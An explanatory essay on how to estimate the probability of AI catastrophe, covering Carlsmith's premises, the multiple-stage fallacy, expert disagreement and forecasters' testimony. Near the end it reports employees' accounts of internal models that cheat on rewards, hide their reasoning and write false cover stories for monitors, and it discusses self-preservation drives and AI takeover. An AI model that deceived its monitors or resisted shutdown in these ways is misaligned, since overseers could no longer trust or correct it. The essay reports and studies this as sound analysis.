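Small changes in the premises' probabilities change the overall estimate a lot. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12.0%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%. Few people could say confidently that 40% is right for the third premise and 50% is wrong. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also says his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% "depending on my mood". In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

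### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. An even chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination. Yudkowsky uses this as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* explains that a forecaster judging a late stage must imagine a world in which all the earlier stages have already happened. For the spring of 2016, Silver probably pictured Trump as he was in 2015 instead of as a candidate who had been winning for months.

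Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In a careless world, each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and in a careful world each has a 10% chance. Before anything happens, every step looks 50% likely, and multiplying the six 50% chances together gives 1.6%. But the correct probability of disaster is about 27%, because it has about a 53% chance in the careless world and almost none in the careful one. After seeing five steps happen, a forecaster should be about 90% sure of the sixth.

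It is hard to raise the later probabilities far enough, especially for people who have learned to distrust high confidence. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that in late March 2016 prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That corresponds to roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Both would have sounded overconfident to anyone who knew that people's 90% predictions often come true less than 90% of the time. However, one election can't show how often the method fails.

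Nate Soares makes this criticism of Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each step will end up near one in 64 with six steps and near one in eight with three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method.

Soares also tried the method. His probabilities for a three-premise version of the argument multiply to 77%, but those for all six premises multiply to 69%. He thinks both figures are too low and takes the gap as a sign that he had made the same mistake. The geometric mean of his six probabilities is about 94%, compared with about 61% for Carlsmith's.

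Carlsmith replied that some arguments do have many steps. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities. He thinks it takes "discriminating taste" to divide an argument into its real steps. In his view, an argument for AI catastrophe needs at least about three, and reasonable people can be unsure about each for different reasons. For instance, how soon powerful AI arrives seems to have little to do with how hard it is to align. The best common factor he could suggest linking the steps was that Yudkowsky might be right about things in general.

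The three-premise version does show where the two men disagree:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| The dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | about 5% | 77% | about 17 |

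The largest part of the gap comes from disagreement about what happens after people start using dangerous systems, and very little comes from when AI will arrive. Soares thinks few AI systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but not of killing everyone, so humanity is unlikely to get a warning. He expects governments would waste a warning if one came, as he thinks they wasted the lesson of the coronavirus. Carlsmith answered that much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island led to a strong reaction against nuclear power. But he found the coronavirus example fairly compelling, and had already been thinking about revising his fifth premise to allow for Soares's first point.

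They could not have learned this by comparing 5% with 77%. The match is imperfect because Soares had a broader and more dangerous kind of AI in mind, so some of the disagreement in the third row may belong in the second row.

### Listing ways to survive

A list of conditions for disaster can make safety look like the normal outcome and disaster like a strange exception that needs a long explanation. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They assume that AI will become extremely powerful and destroy humanity unless something prevents it, and then list four things that might:

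- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable any AI that aims to destroy humanity.

The three philosophers say this puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk, since stories of survival may be as speculative as stories of destruction. Examining those stories of survival is useful for anyone who feels safe without knowing why. But a burden of proof determines who has to argue, and it doesn't supply a probability when neither side is convincing. Someone who finds stories of both kinds unconvincing still has to divide 100% between disaster and survival.

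On this model, humanity dies out only if all four stories fail, so the probability of destruction is again a product. If each story has a 50% chance of working after the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that the problems facing each story make the most optimistic figures unreasonable, and that the risk is at least 5%. For example, someone who gives the first two stories a combined 80% chance must give the last two a combined chance of more than 75% to keep the risk below 5%.

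Although the list is about survival, it has the feature Soares complained of. Each extra way to survive is one more thing that must fail for catastrophe to happen, so adding a fifth story with a 50% chance would cut the estimate from 6.25% to about 3%. Soares wanted a list of things that must all go right. His example requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a research community that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it (60%). These figures, which he says aren't his own, give humanity a 22.5% chance of surviving to 2070.

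A person's probabilities of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100% to be coherent, but Carlsmith's 5.1% for catastrophe and the 22.5% for survival in Soares's example add up to only 27.6%. The remaining 72.4% covers futures in which at least one condition on each list fails. Humanity survives in all of these futures if Carlsmith's list covers every route to disaster, but in none of them if Soares's list covers every route to survival. People who multiply carefully can therefore still disagree enormously, depending on which outcome they assign to these futures.

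Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without meeting all three of Soares's conditions, since even a weak research community could solve an easy problem. Soares could likewise object that a disaster might happen without all of Carlsmith's steps. In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) concludes more generally that a list of steps to disaster gives a lower bound on the risk because it leaves out some disasters, while a list of survival stories gives an upper bound because it leaves out some ways to survive. He recommends using both. The bounds hold only if the probabilities on each list are right.

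Dung also found a missing story, in which friendly AI systems keep hostile ones in check. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this, and that their method therefore gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is much too high. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list will miss a few reasons, but it would be odd if one of those kept the friend away. However, we know the usual reasons because we have been to many parties, and nobody has the same experience of civilisations surviving AI.

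The two published estimates also can't simply serve as Dung's two bounds, because they cover different periods. Carlsmith's estimate covers the years to 2070, while the one in *AI Survival Stories* covers a few thousand years. Over 3,000 years, even a constant risk of one in ten thousand a year adds up to about 26%.

### How splitting an event changes its judged probability

Psychologists have found that people's probabilities depend on how finely someone describes the possibilities. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that the probability people give to a described event equals the support that comes to mind for that description, divided by the total support for it and its alternative. If catastrophe has a support of 2 and survival 8, the judged probability of catastrophe is 20%.

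When someone splits catastrophe into several routes, they think of evidence for each one, and the separate amounts usually add up to more than the original amount. If the separate amounts came to 3.5, the judged probability would rise to about 30%, although nobody had learned anything new about AI. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people put the probability that a random death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. More than 90% of American deaths are in fact natural, so the higher figure was closer here, but the same effect would also raise an estimate that was already too high.

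The theory applies to a list of routes to disaster, any one of which would be enough. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the resulting mistake as the mirror image of the one Yudkowsky identified. If there are ten independent routes, each with a 2% chance, the total risk is 18%. A forecaster who gives each route 5%, which seems almost as low, gets a total of 40%. Splitting survival into separate stories could make it look more likely in the same way.

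Carlsmith's premises must all be true together, so support theory doesn't predict that listing them will raise his estimate. An older finding supports multiplying the probabilities of such premises, because people overestimate the chance that a whole series of things will happen. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, quotes Kahneman's explanation that people start from the probability of a single stage and don't adjust far enough. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a long story of AI takeover would correct this error.

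Splitting a problem into parts doesn't always make an estimate more accurate. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested this on quantities whose true values were known. Splitting helped when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but otherwise it often made their answers worse. People are unsure about AI catastrophe, but a probability between 5% and 80% is not an extreme quantity like the number of cigarettes a country smokes in a year. The study therefore gives the researcher no strong reason to prefer either of her two estimates.

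### "Dissolving AI Risk" and the choice of average

People who are unsure of every premise might try to include that uncertainty in the calculation. Bates does this with Carlsmith's model in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* and concludes that the best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%. He argues that ordinary averages mislead when the possible values span several orders of magnitude, and prefers to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

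That claim could be true even if the risk is much higher than 3%. Suppose there is a 60% chance that we live in a world where AI has a 1% chance of causing catastrophe, and a 40% chance that we live in one where it has a 30% chance. Our probability of catastrophe should then be 12.6%, even though we probably live in the safer world, because the estimate has to include the risk in the other one.

The 1.6% figure depends on averaging odds geometrically, which means multiplying them and taking a root. The result can differ greatly from the ordinary average of the probabilities. For example, the ordinary average of 1% and 50% is 25.5%, but the geometric mean of their odds, 1:99 and 1:1, is about 1:10, or a probability of 9%.

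In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, one reader asked what could justify forming a probability over possible worlds this way. Another thought the geometric mean of odds was a good default for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, but said there were exceptions and that the philosopher Toby Ord had objected to it.

The reader's question matters because the method treats differences of opinion and possible states of the world alike. If one expert says 1% and another says 50%, there may be good reasons to combine their forecasts geometrically. But if a single person thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, the rules of probability require an overall estimate of 25.5%. The essay is right that a few high values can dominate an average, but that doesn't justify reducing their influence. The calculation also assumes Carlsmith's six steps, so it leaves out any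 disaster that doesn't follow them.

### When the gut and the premises disagree

Carlsmith came to distrust his own 5% estimate by imagining how he would feel later. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he points out that estimates of 5% overall and 65% for the first premise imply a risk of about 8% once such AI exists. To be consistent, he would have to look at machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion and feel 92% sure that things would be fine. He expected to be much more frightened than that, and concluded that 5% was too low.

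For years he found the arguments strong, but the danger didn't feel real to him. When he asked someone at a research institute how to picture AI killing people, the answer was "whirling knives". At first he took his lack of fear as a reason to doubt the arguments. He later gave it less weight because he noticed that his gut feelings changed in response to things he already knew. In 2023, for instance, researchers put 25 AI characters in a simulated town, and seeing a picture of it made him feel that we were more likely to be living in a simulation ourselves, though a friend had predicted such simulations months before and he had not doubted it.

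Intuition can also be too strong when the danger is close. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is afraid of flying and knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane. They shouldn't raise their estimate now for that reason. He says that whether to trust a future feeling is a judgment call, but he mostly trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen more by then. This reason holds only to the extent that the future fear would come from new information.

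If he did trust it, his 5% was inconsistent. A coherent person can never think there is more than a 50% chance that their probability of something will later double, yet Carlsmith's more than doubled in about a year. He allows that new evidence might explain this, but thinks he may have been wrong in 2021. Estimates that change with mood are harder to defend. One reader calculated that someone following the rules of probability would have less than a 0.5% chance of swinging from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Katja Grace, another researcher, suggested to Carlsmith that people can keep only part of their evidence in mind at once. If so, a person's overall feeling on any one day is a poor summary of what they know, while written premises at least stay the same from day to day.

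The researcher can also use premises to check how much of her 80% estimate could rest on her unspoken sense. Suppose her stated reasons support a 90% chance that someone builds extremely powerful AI by 2100, a 75% chance that nobody has learned to align it by then, and a 60% chance that it then causes permanent catastrophe. The product is about 40%. Her sense of how alignment proposals will fail bears mainly on the second premise, and even if it made her certain of that premise, the product would rise only to 54%. To reach 80%, she would also have to raise the other two, for example to 95% and 85%.

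She might answer that the way proposals fail also tells her how badly an unaligned AI would behave, or that the three premises leave out some disasters. Either answer would be specific enough for her colleague to examine. If she can't find any premise to change, she shouldn't automatically discard the 80%, because she may be responding to a connection between the premises that she hasn't noticed. But she should be less sure of both numbers, and a range from 40% to 80% would describe her position better than either number.

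Her colleague can't avoid intuition by multiplying probabilities, because each premise needs a probability of its own. Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise draws partly on personal opinion, and he says he hasn't thought very much about the 95% for the last. He chose premises that felt like the right "chunks", and he tried to adjust "hazily" for the fact that his friends and colleagues are mostly people who worry about AI. Splitting the premises further would produce smaller premises that also need probabilities.

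Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose the colleague is 80% sure that Carlsmith's argument is sound. He puts the risk at 5% if it is and 30% if it isn't, so his overall probability is 10%. More than half of that comes from the 30% estimate, which he has to make without Carlsmith's argument.

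New evidence about one premise can be just as difficult to use. After the faster AI progress of 2026, someone might raise the probability of Carlsmith's first premise from 65% to 95%. If the other five probabilities stayed the same, the risk would rise from 5.1% to 7.5%. But Soares thinks humanity's chances would be much better if such AI arrived after 2070, so on his view an early arrival should raise the probabilities of the later premises as well. How far to raise them has to be judged separately, because multiplying the probabilities doesn't determine it.

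## Machine-learning practitioners and alignment theorists as rival experts

Someone who must assign a probability to each of Carlsmith's premises but doubts their own judgment might ask the people who know AI best. Two groups claim to be those people, and each thinks the other lacks the relevant experience. Machine-learning practitioners say that building AI systems gives them a feel for what the systems will and won't do. Alignment theorists say that they have thought long enough about goals and optimisation to see dangers that today's systems are too weak to display.

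### What each side claims to know

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, quotes the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt on the two ways of thinking. The engineering approach starts from problems in existing systems and is "both in touch with and anchored on current state-of-the-art systems". The philosophy approach considers very advanced systems and accepts thought experiments that no current system could carry out. Steinhardt's word "anchored" can imply a weakness as well as a strength, since people who know today's systems well may overestimate how much later ones will resemble them.

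Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the risk of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his argument from a podcast interview. He expects AI to improve gradually and defences to keep up, as they have with earlier technologies. He also expects people's own AI assistants to block other AIs' attempts to manipulate them, much as a spam filter would. Other practitioners appeal more directly to what models are like. One of Field's respondents wrote that language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives".

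On the other side, Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who grasps what all strong planning has in common can see the danger before a system shows it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, compares controlling a superintelligence permanently to building a perpetual motion machine, because software that rewrites itself would have to stay free of errors for a century or more. He doesn't think skill at building AI makes someone an expert on its safety, and Field quotes him as saying that "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert".

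Neither kind of experience leads people to a single number. Geoffrey Hinton did as much as LeCun to create deep learning, yet *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists him at about 50%. If building neural networks gave people a reliable sense of how likely catastrophe is, the two men's estimates should be much closer. Paul Christiano has done both kinds of work. According to Grey and Segerie, he ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI and later the Alignment Research Center. The same list puts him at about 50% too. His estimate is weak grounds for settling the disagreement, because he is one person and his figure may have little to do with either kind of work.

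### Doing the work and talking about it

Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently with the people who do it. Outsiders can gain interactional expertise by spending a long time with practitioners. In *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015), they argue that someone with only interactional expertise can make technical judgments as good as a practitioner's. Their examples include sports coaches who never played and scientists who review grant applications outside their own speciality.

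Collins, a sociologist, joined the physicists building gravitational-wave detectors in the mid-1990s. After nearly a decade, he passed as one of them in an imitation game, in which judges compare an expert's answers with a pretender's. The organisers barred mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove differences of style.

In 2000, Collins had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector. Barish's team was building an instrument with arms 4 kilometres long, and had a 40-metre prototype. Barish said the prototype had already brought the noise down to roughly the level LIGO needed, so the longer arms would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the instrument that the large detector would need. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that adding it could introduce new noise.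 But he called this "technical noise", which takes hard work to remove but doesn't threaten the design.

A theorist who asks whether a safety method will still work on much stronger AI is asking the same kind of question. Collins got his concession without having built a detector, although he drew on the arguments of a disaffected LIGO scientist. But LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015, so Barish was right that his team could deal with the noise. Collins had found a real gap in the argument but couldn't tell how much it mattered. LIGO's builders could keep adjusting the instrument until it worked, but many alignment theorists deny that AI developers will have that chance.

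Collins and Evans warn that a clear explanation of a science can make readers feel they understand it when they don't. A practitioner who has read a couple of articles about alignment runs this risk. Collins and Evans also warn that people who talk about a practice without doing it will gradually lose their grasp of it unless they keep talking to those who do. A theorist who formed a picture of AI before deep learning, and has since spent little time with people who train models, may have this problem.

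Neither machine-learning practitioners nor alignment theorists seem to learn from their work how to judge the probability of catastrophe. Practitioners learn how training changes a model's behaviour, and theorists learn how safety proposals fail. Both kinds of knowledge bear on p(doom), but so does the conduct of governments and companies, which neither group studies professionally. Interactional expertise doesn't supply the missing skill, because an outsider can acquire it only from people who do the work, and nobody has experience of observing which civilisations survive superintelligent AI.

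### Field's survey

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship that funded the survey.

The opinions of respondents to Field's survey formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off if they misbehave, and that others overstate the risk. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Field also compared how strongly each profession agreed with the survey's statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is better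 at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

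The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered, so their answers are weak evidence about the profession. The groups nearly agreed about self-preservation but differed much more on whether an off switch would work and whether present methods could lead to AGI. Some of the practitioners' calm may therefore have come from doubting that AI would advance very far, and the progress of 2026 has made that doubt much harder to defend.

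Many respondents didn't know the theorists' vocabulary. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that most goals give an AI reasons to preserve itself and gain power, and 58% had at most heard of "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The safety researchers knew slightly less about the harder machine-learning concepts.

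Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The survey gives only modest support for this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. 43% of respondents were unfamiliar with the term "empirical risk minimisation", which means choosing the model with the lowest average error on its training data, but many of them have probably done this. Half the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most didn't know the term "instrumental convergence".

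Unfamiliarity could also result from scepticism, since people who find an idea silly seldom read more about it. Field had each respondent read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. None of the texts changed their opinions much. A few minutes of reading is a poor test of what a year of study would do, but the result is no evidence that practitioners would change their minds if someone just told them the arguments.

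### Where the arguments divide

In a study that first appeared in December 2025, Koçak and colleagues looked at arguments instead of vocabulary. They used language models to extract the reasoning about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, then compared pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. In each pair, they looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

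| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

LeCun, a machine-learning practitioner, and Yampolskiy, an alignment theorist, disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether many well-behaved AIs could make a failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster with no second chance. Practitioners mainly know how present models behave, and none of these disagreements is about that. LeCun may have a better feel than Yampolskiy for the pace of improvement, but his hands-on experience is little help in judging whether people could recover from a disaster that has never happened.

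The study divides speakers by opinion, not profession, so it can't show that practitioners and theorists reason differently. It also covers only what people said. For three-quarters of the conclusions, the speaker left out at least one premise, which the language models had to supply. Nearly a third of the causal premises went unstated. Many of these are probably things the speakers thought too obvious to mention, like Collins's mismatched saliences. But the method can recover a missing premise only if the argument needs it. If LeCun also relies on a feel for neural networks that never enters his argument, the study would miss it.

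### Employees who have seen the unreleased models

Some of the most worried people are practitioners. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources gave technical reasons, saying that models that learn by earning rewards get better at cheating to earn them, and that the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

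The employees' remaining grounds are presumably test results and incidents that their employers keep confidential. Unlike the theorist's insight or the practitioner's feel, this evidence can be put into words, so an outside expert who signed a confidentiality agreement could examine it.

Disclosure might not end the argument, though. According to Mills, some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want their companies to stop training new models. They disagree even though they have access to much more of the evidence than the public does. Two dozen anonymous sources also can't establish how common the worry is. And someone can think a model is unsafe to release without having a high p(doom).

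### The insight that David Lewis lacked

A practitioner and a theorist may still disagree after telling each other everything they can. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen had this kind of disagreement with David Lewis. Van Inwagen believes that people can't have free will if the past and the laws of nature fix everything they do. Lewis thought they could, and van Inwagen granted that Lewis was formidably intelligent and understood every argument against his view. Van Inwagen suggested that he might have an insight that he couldn't convey to Lewis.

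Hanson saw van Inwagen's continued disagreement with someone as clever as Lewis as a sign of bias. *Reasonable Disagreement*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, defends van Inwagen. It argues that disagreements between philosophers are too persistent to come only from beliefs they can communicate, so philosophers must also hold some they can't communicate, which are insights when true. On this view, both men can be reasonable if they have considered everything they know to be relevant and nothing either says has exposed a mistake.

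The first step is doubtful, because people may also keep disagreeing out of stubbornness or because they weigh the same reasons differently. More importantly, the post grants that a person can't tell a real insight from an error that feels the same. Lewis could therefore have claimed an incommunicable insight too. LeCun could say that years of building neural networks let him see that AI will be manageable, and Yudkowsky could say that years of thinking about optimisation let him see that it won't. Both would have the same feeling of insight, but at least one of them would be badly wrong.

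Feldman rejects this kind of defence in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*. He imagines two honest people with equally good eyesight looking out of a window at a college lawn. One seems to see the dean standing there, and the other sees nobody. Each is justified in believing what they seem to see until they talk to each other. After that, each knows that one of them has made a strange mistake, but neither has any reason to think it was the other, so both should suspend judgment.

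Feldman thinks other people's private insights count as evidence too, because "evidence of evidence is evidence". A theorist who learns that an equally capable practitioner has a strong sense that AI will be safe gains some evidence that it will be, even though she can't experience that sense herself. If she counts only her own insight, she is favouring it because it is hers.

### Moving or standing firm

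Feldman's argument applies to epistemic peers, people who are roughly equal in intelligence, reasoning and background information. He sees two options for peers who have shared their evidence as fully as they can. The first is the "hard line", that the evidence supports only one side and whoever follows the evidence is justified. He accepts the hard line for disputes about astrology but finds it implausible when thoughtful, well-informed people disagree. In those cases he recommends the second option, suspending judgment.

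Someone who holds a probability has to decide how far to revise it. If a theorist says 90% and a practitioner says 1%, the ordinary average is about 46%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about 23%. They could instead set both impressions aside, as the two people at the window do, and keep only what their shared arguments support. Feldman's principle doesn't specify which of these methods to use.

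In the comments on *Reasonable Disagreement*, its author objects that the fact of disagreement has no bearing on the question being disputed. The example is another dispute between Lewis and van Inwagen, about how things persist through time, where adding "we disagree" to either man's argument would neither support nor weaken any of his reasons. But when a second accountant gets a different total from the same accounts, that is a good reason to doubt the first total, even though the second total isn't one of the figures in the accounts. Another objection is that philosophers disagree about whether people should move towards their peers' views, so anyone who always does so should become less confident in that rule.

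Experts can move their probabilities towards the other side's without giving up their own work. In another of Feldman's examples, two travellers reach a fork that isn't on their map, and each can sensibly pick a road without believing it is the right one. He adds that the search for truth may go best if people keep arguing for what seems true to them. LeCun and Yudkowsky could likewise keep pursuing opposite research programmes while both held probabilities much nearer the middle.

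### What would break the tie

Feldman's conclusion depends on neither side having a reason to think itself the better judge. He says that a side with such a reason can state it, and both sides can then assess it. An insight that nobody can put into words could therefore still prevail, but only if someone can state a reason to trust it.

A record of predictions about how new models will behave could help show whether machine-learning practitioners or alignment theorists have better intuitions, although it would miss any dangers that appear only in much stronger AI. The two groups should choose questions on which they differ widely, because a correct prediction that both made would not show whose intuitions are better.

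A second test could use Collins and Evans's imitation game. Theorists would try to answer technical questions as practitioners do, and practitioners would try to answer as theorists do. Researchers could then follow people as they learned the other side's subject. If practitioners became more worried once they could pass as theorists, while theorists stayed worried once they could pass as practitioners, the practitioners' calm would seem to depend partly on not knowing the theory. If instead theorists became less worried and practitioners stayed calm, the theorists' alarm would seem to depend on not knowing how models behave. Researchers would have to assign the training at random, because people who volunteer may already be leaning towards the other side.

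## What an unexplained estimate is worth to other people

Nobody has run these tests, but people outside both groups still have to decide how much weight to give the experts' numbers. They can't examine the sense behind the researcher's 80%, but her estimate may still be useful. In *Experts* (2001), Goldman, the philosopher who argued for reliabilism, points out that a listener who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons to think the expert has good ones. Most patients can't read an X-ray, but they may know that their radiologist is rarely wrong. An unexplained estimate is a kind of testimony, and listeners can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to change their own probability in response.

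### From one forecaster to five

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that the risk is high. By "high" he means that someone who properly weighed all of today's evidence would put the probability of catastrophe at 50%. If the risk isn't high, he thinks they would put it at 1%. His own probability of catastrophe is therefore about 3.5%.

He then hears that a forecaster considers catastrophe likely. He believes she would say this with a probability of 0.9 if the risk is high and 0.3 if it isn't, so hearing it multiplies his odds that the risk is high by three, from 1:19 to 3:19. He should now see about a 14% chance that the risk is high, and his p(doom) should rise to about 7.7%, which is more than double what it was before, on her word alone, but still far below 80%.

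How strongly a forecaster's alarm counts as evidence of high risk depends only on how many times more likely she is to raise it when the risk is high than when it isn't. If she would raise it whatever the risk, it gives a listener no information. If she would raise it only 20% of the time when the risk is high, but 1% of the time when it isn't, it would move a listener who thought there was a 5% chance that the risk was high to 51%, because she so rarely raises a false alarm.

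To set these numbers, the listener needs some idea of what the forecaster would have said if the risk were low. It would help to know whether she has feared other technologies that turned out to be harmless, and what she would lose by changing her mind. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence about an expert, which are her arguments, whether other experts agree, how they rate her competence, her interests and biases, and her track record. A forecaster who gives no reasons withholds her arguments. Listeners also can't see whether one expert keeps answering the other's objections while her own go unanswered, which Goldman thinks can help people who don't understand the arguments.

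The listener should also ask which forecasters looked at the question and did not raise an alarm. On the same numbers, each of them divides the listener's odds by seven (0.7 divided by 0.1). Five independent alarms would raise his probability from 5% to about 93%, but two independent forecasters who raised no alarm would lower it to 21%. A listener who learns about forecasters only from headlines may never hear about the ones who raised no alarm.

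### When agreement adds nothing

Goldman shows that the second of two alarms multiplies the odds by this ratio:

P(second alarm | first alarm, high risk) ÷ P(second alarm | first alarm, low risk)

If the second forecaster always repeats the first, both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 if he repeats her only 40% of the time, as long as he is equally likely to do so whether she is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

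The table compares independent forecasters with two other groups. In one, each later forecaster checks the first forecaster's reasons, and agrees 90% of the time if the risk is high and 60% if it isn't. In the other, the later forecasters simply repeat the first.

| Number of alarms | Independent | Later forecasters check the first | Later forecasters repeat the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
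| 2 | 32% | 19% | 14% |
| 5 | 93% | 44% | 14% |

The case in the middle column is possible only if the first forecaster gives reasons that the others can check. People who agree with an unexplained estimate either have grounds of their own or are just repeating it.

The philosopher David Coady says in *When experts disagree* (2006) that agreement among people who aren't independent can have some value. If followers chose their leader carefully, her having many of them is evidence that she is reliable. This is a reason to give her testimony more weight, but the listener would still be wrong to count each follower as another witness.

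Forecasting tournaments can also make forecasts less independent. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored for decades, so the organisers of the 2022 tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. AI as Normal Technology points out that the tournament's published medians now give future participants an obvious number to aim at. Forecasts in later tournaments could therefore agree more closely even if nobody has learned anything about AI.

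### Ten per cent from 241 models

Language models provide a clear example of agreement that probably comes from shared sources. Kauk's study put the question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers to 241 models from 33 developers, five times at every reasoning setting available for each model.

| | 1,321 AI researchers | 241 language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
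| Middle 90% of answers | 0 to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

Treating the models as independent would make very weak evidence look strong. If each answer were 1.02 times as likely when the risk is high as when it is low, 241 answers would raise a listener's probability that the risk is high from 5% to 86%. But the models learned from much of the same writing, which may have included this question and its published answers. A listener who has already taken the human forecasts into account learns little from models that blend those forecasts.

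Some results could suggest that the models do more than repeat what people have written. The typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest, and more expensive models tend to be more capable. Their higher estimates may reflect a better understanding of the danger, or only a wider knowledge of the literature on it. Letting models reason for longer barely changed their estimates, though it raised the upper end of the range they gave.

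Newer models also agree more closely. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among later ones. Kauk notes that newer models may share more training data, which could explain the closer agreement. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers withhold published figures from training. If they did, the agreement would be better evidence. Until then, three chatbots that all answer "10%" are probably not giving three independent opinions.

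### What the number includes

Even a listener who trusts a forecaster can misread her number if he doesn't know which convention she follows. Richard Ngo's *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023) describes two. Under "inside view norms", people report what their own model of the world implies. Under "Knightian norms", they first allow for flaws and gaps in the model that they can't identify. For example, someone 200 years ago who wondered whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023 would have compared it with the sciences they could imagine, which probably wouldn't have included computer science.

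Suppose a speaker puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 90% because she sees very few ways for humanity to survive. A listener who assumes she has already allowed for the unknown will think she is claiming to foresee the future better than anyone can. They will argue about whether anyone can be that confident, and he will never hear her reasons. Ngo says this kept happening in his debate with Yudkowsky, and that most people would stop listening much sooner than he did.

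The listener can also make the opposite mistake and correct for possible bias that the estimate already accounts for. The 3.38% in *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, for example, includes a large reduction for this, and someone who hears only that figure may lower it again for overconfidence.

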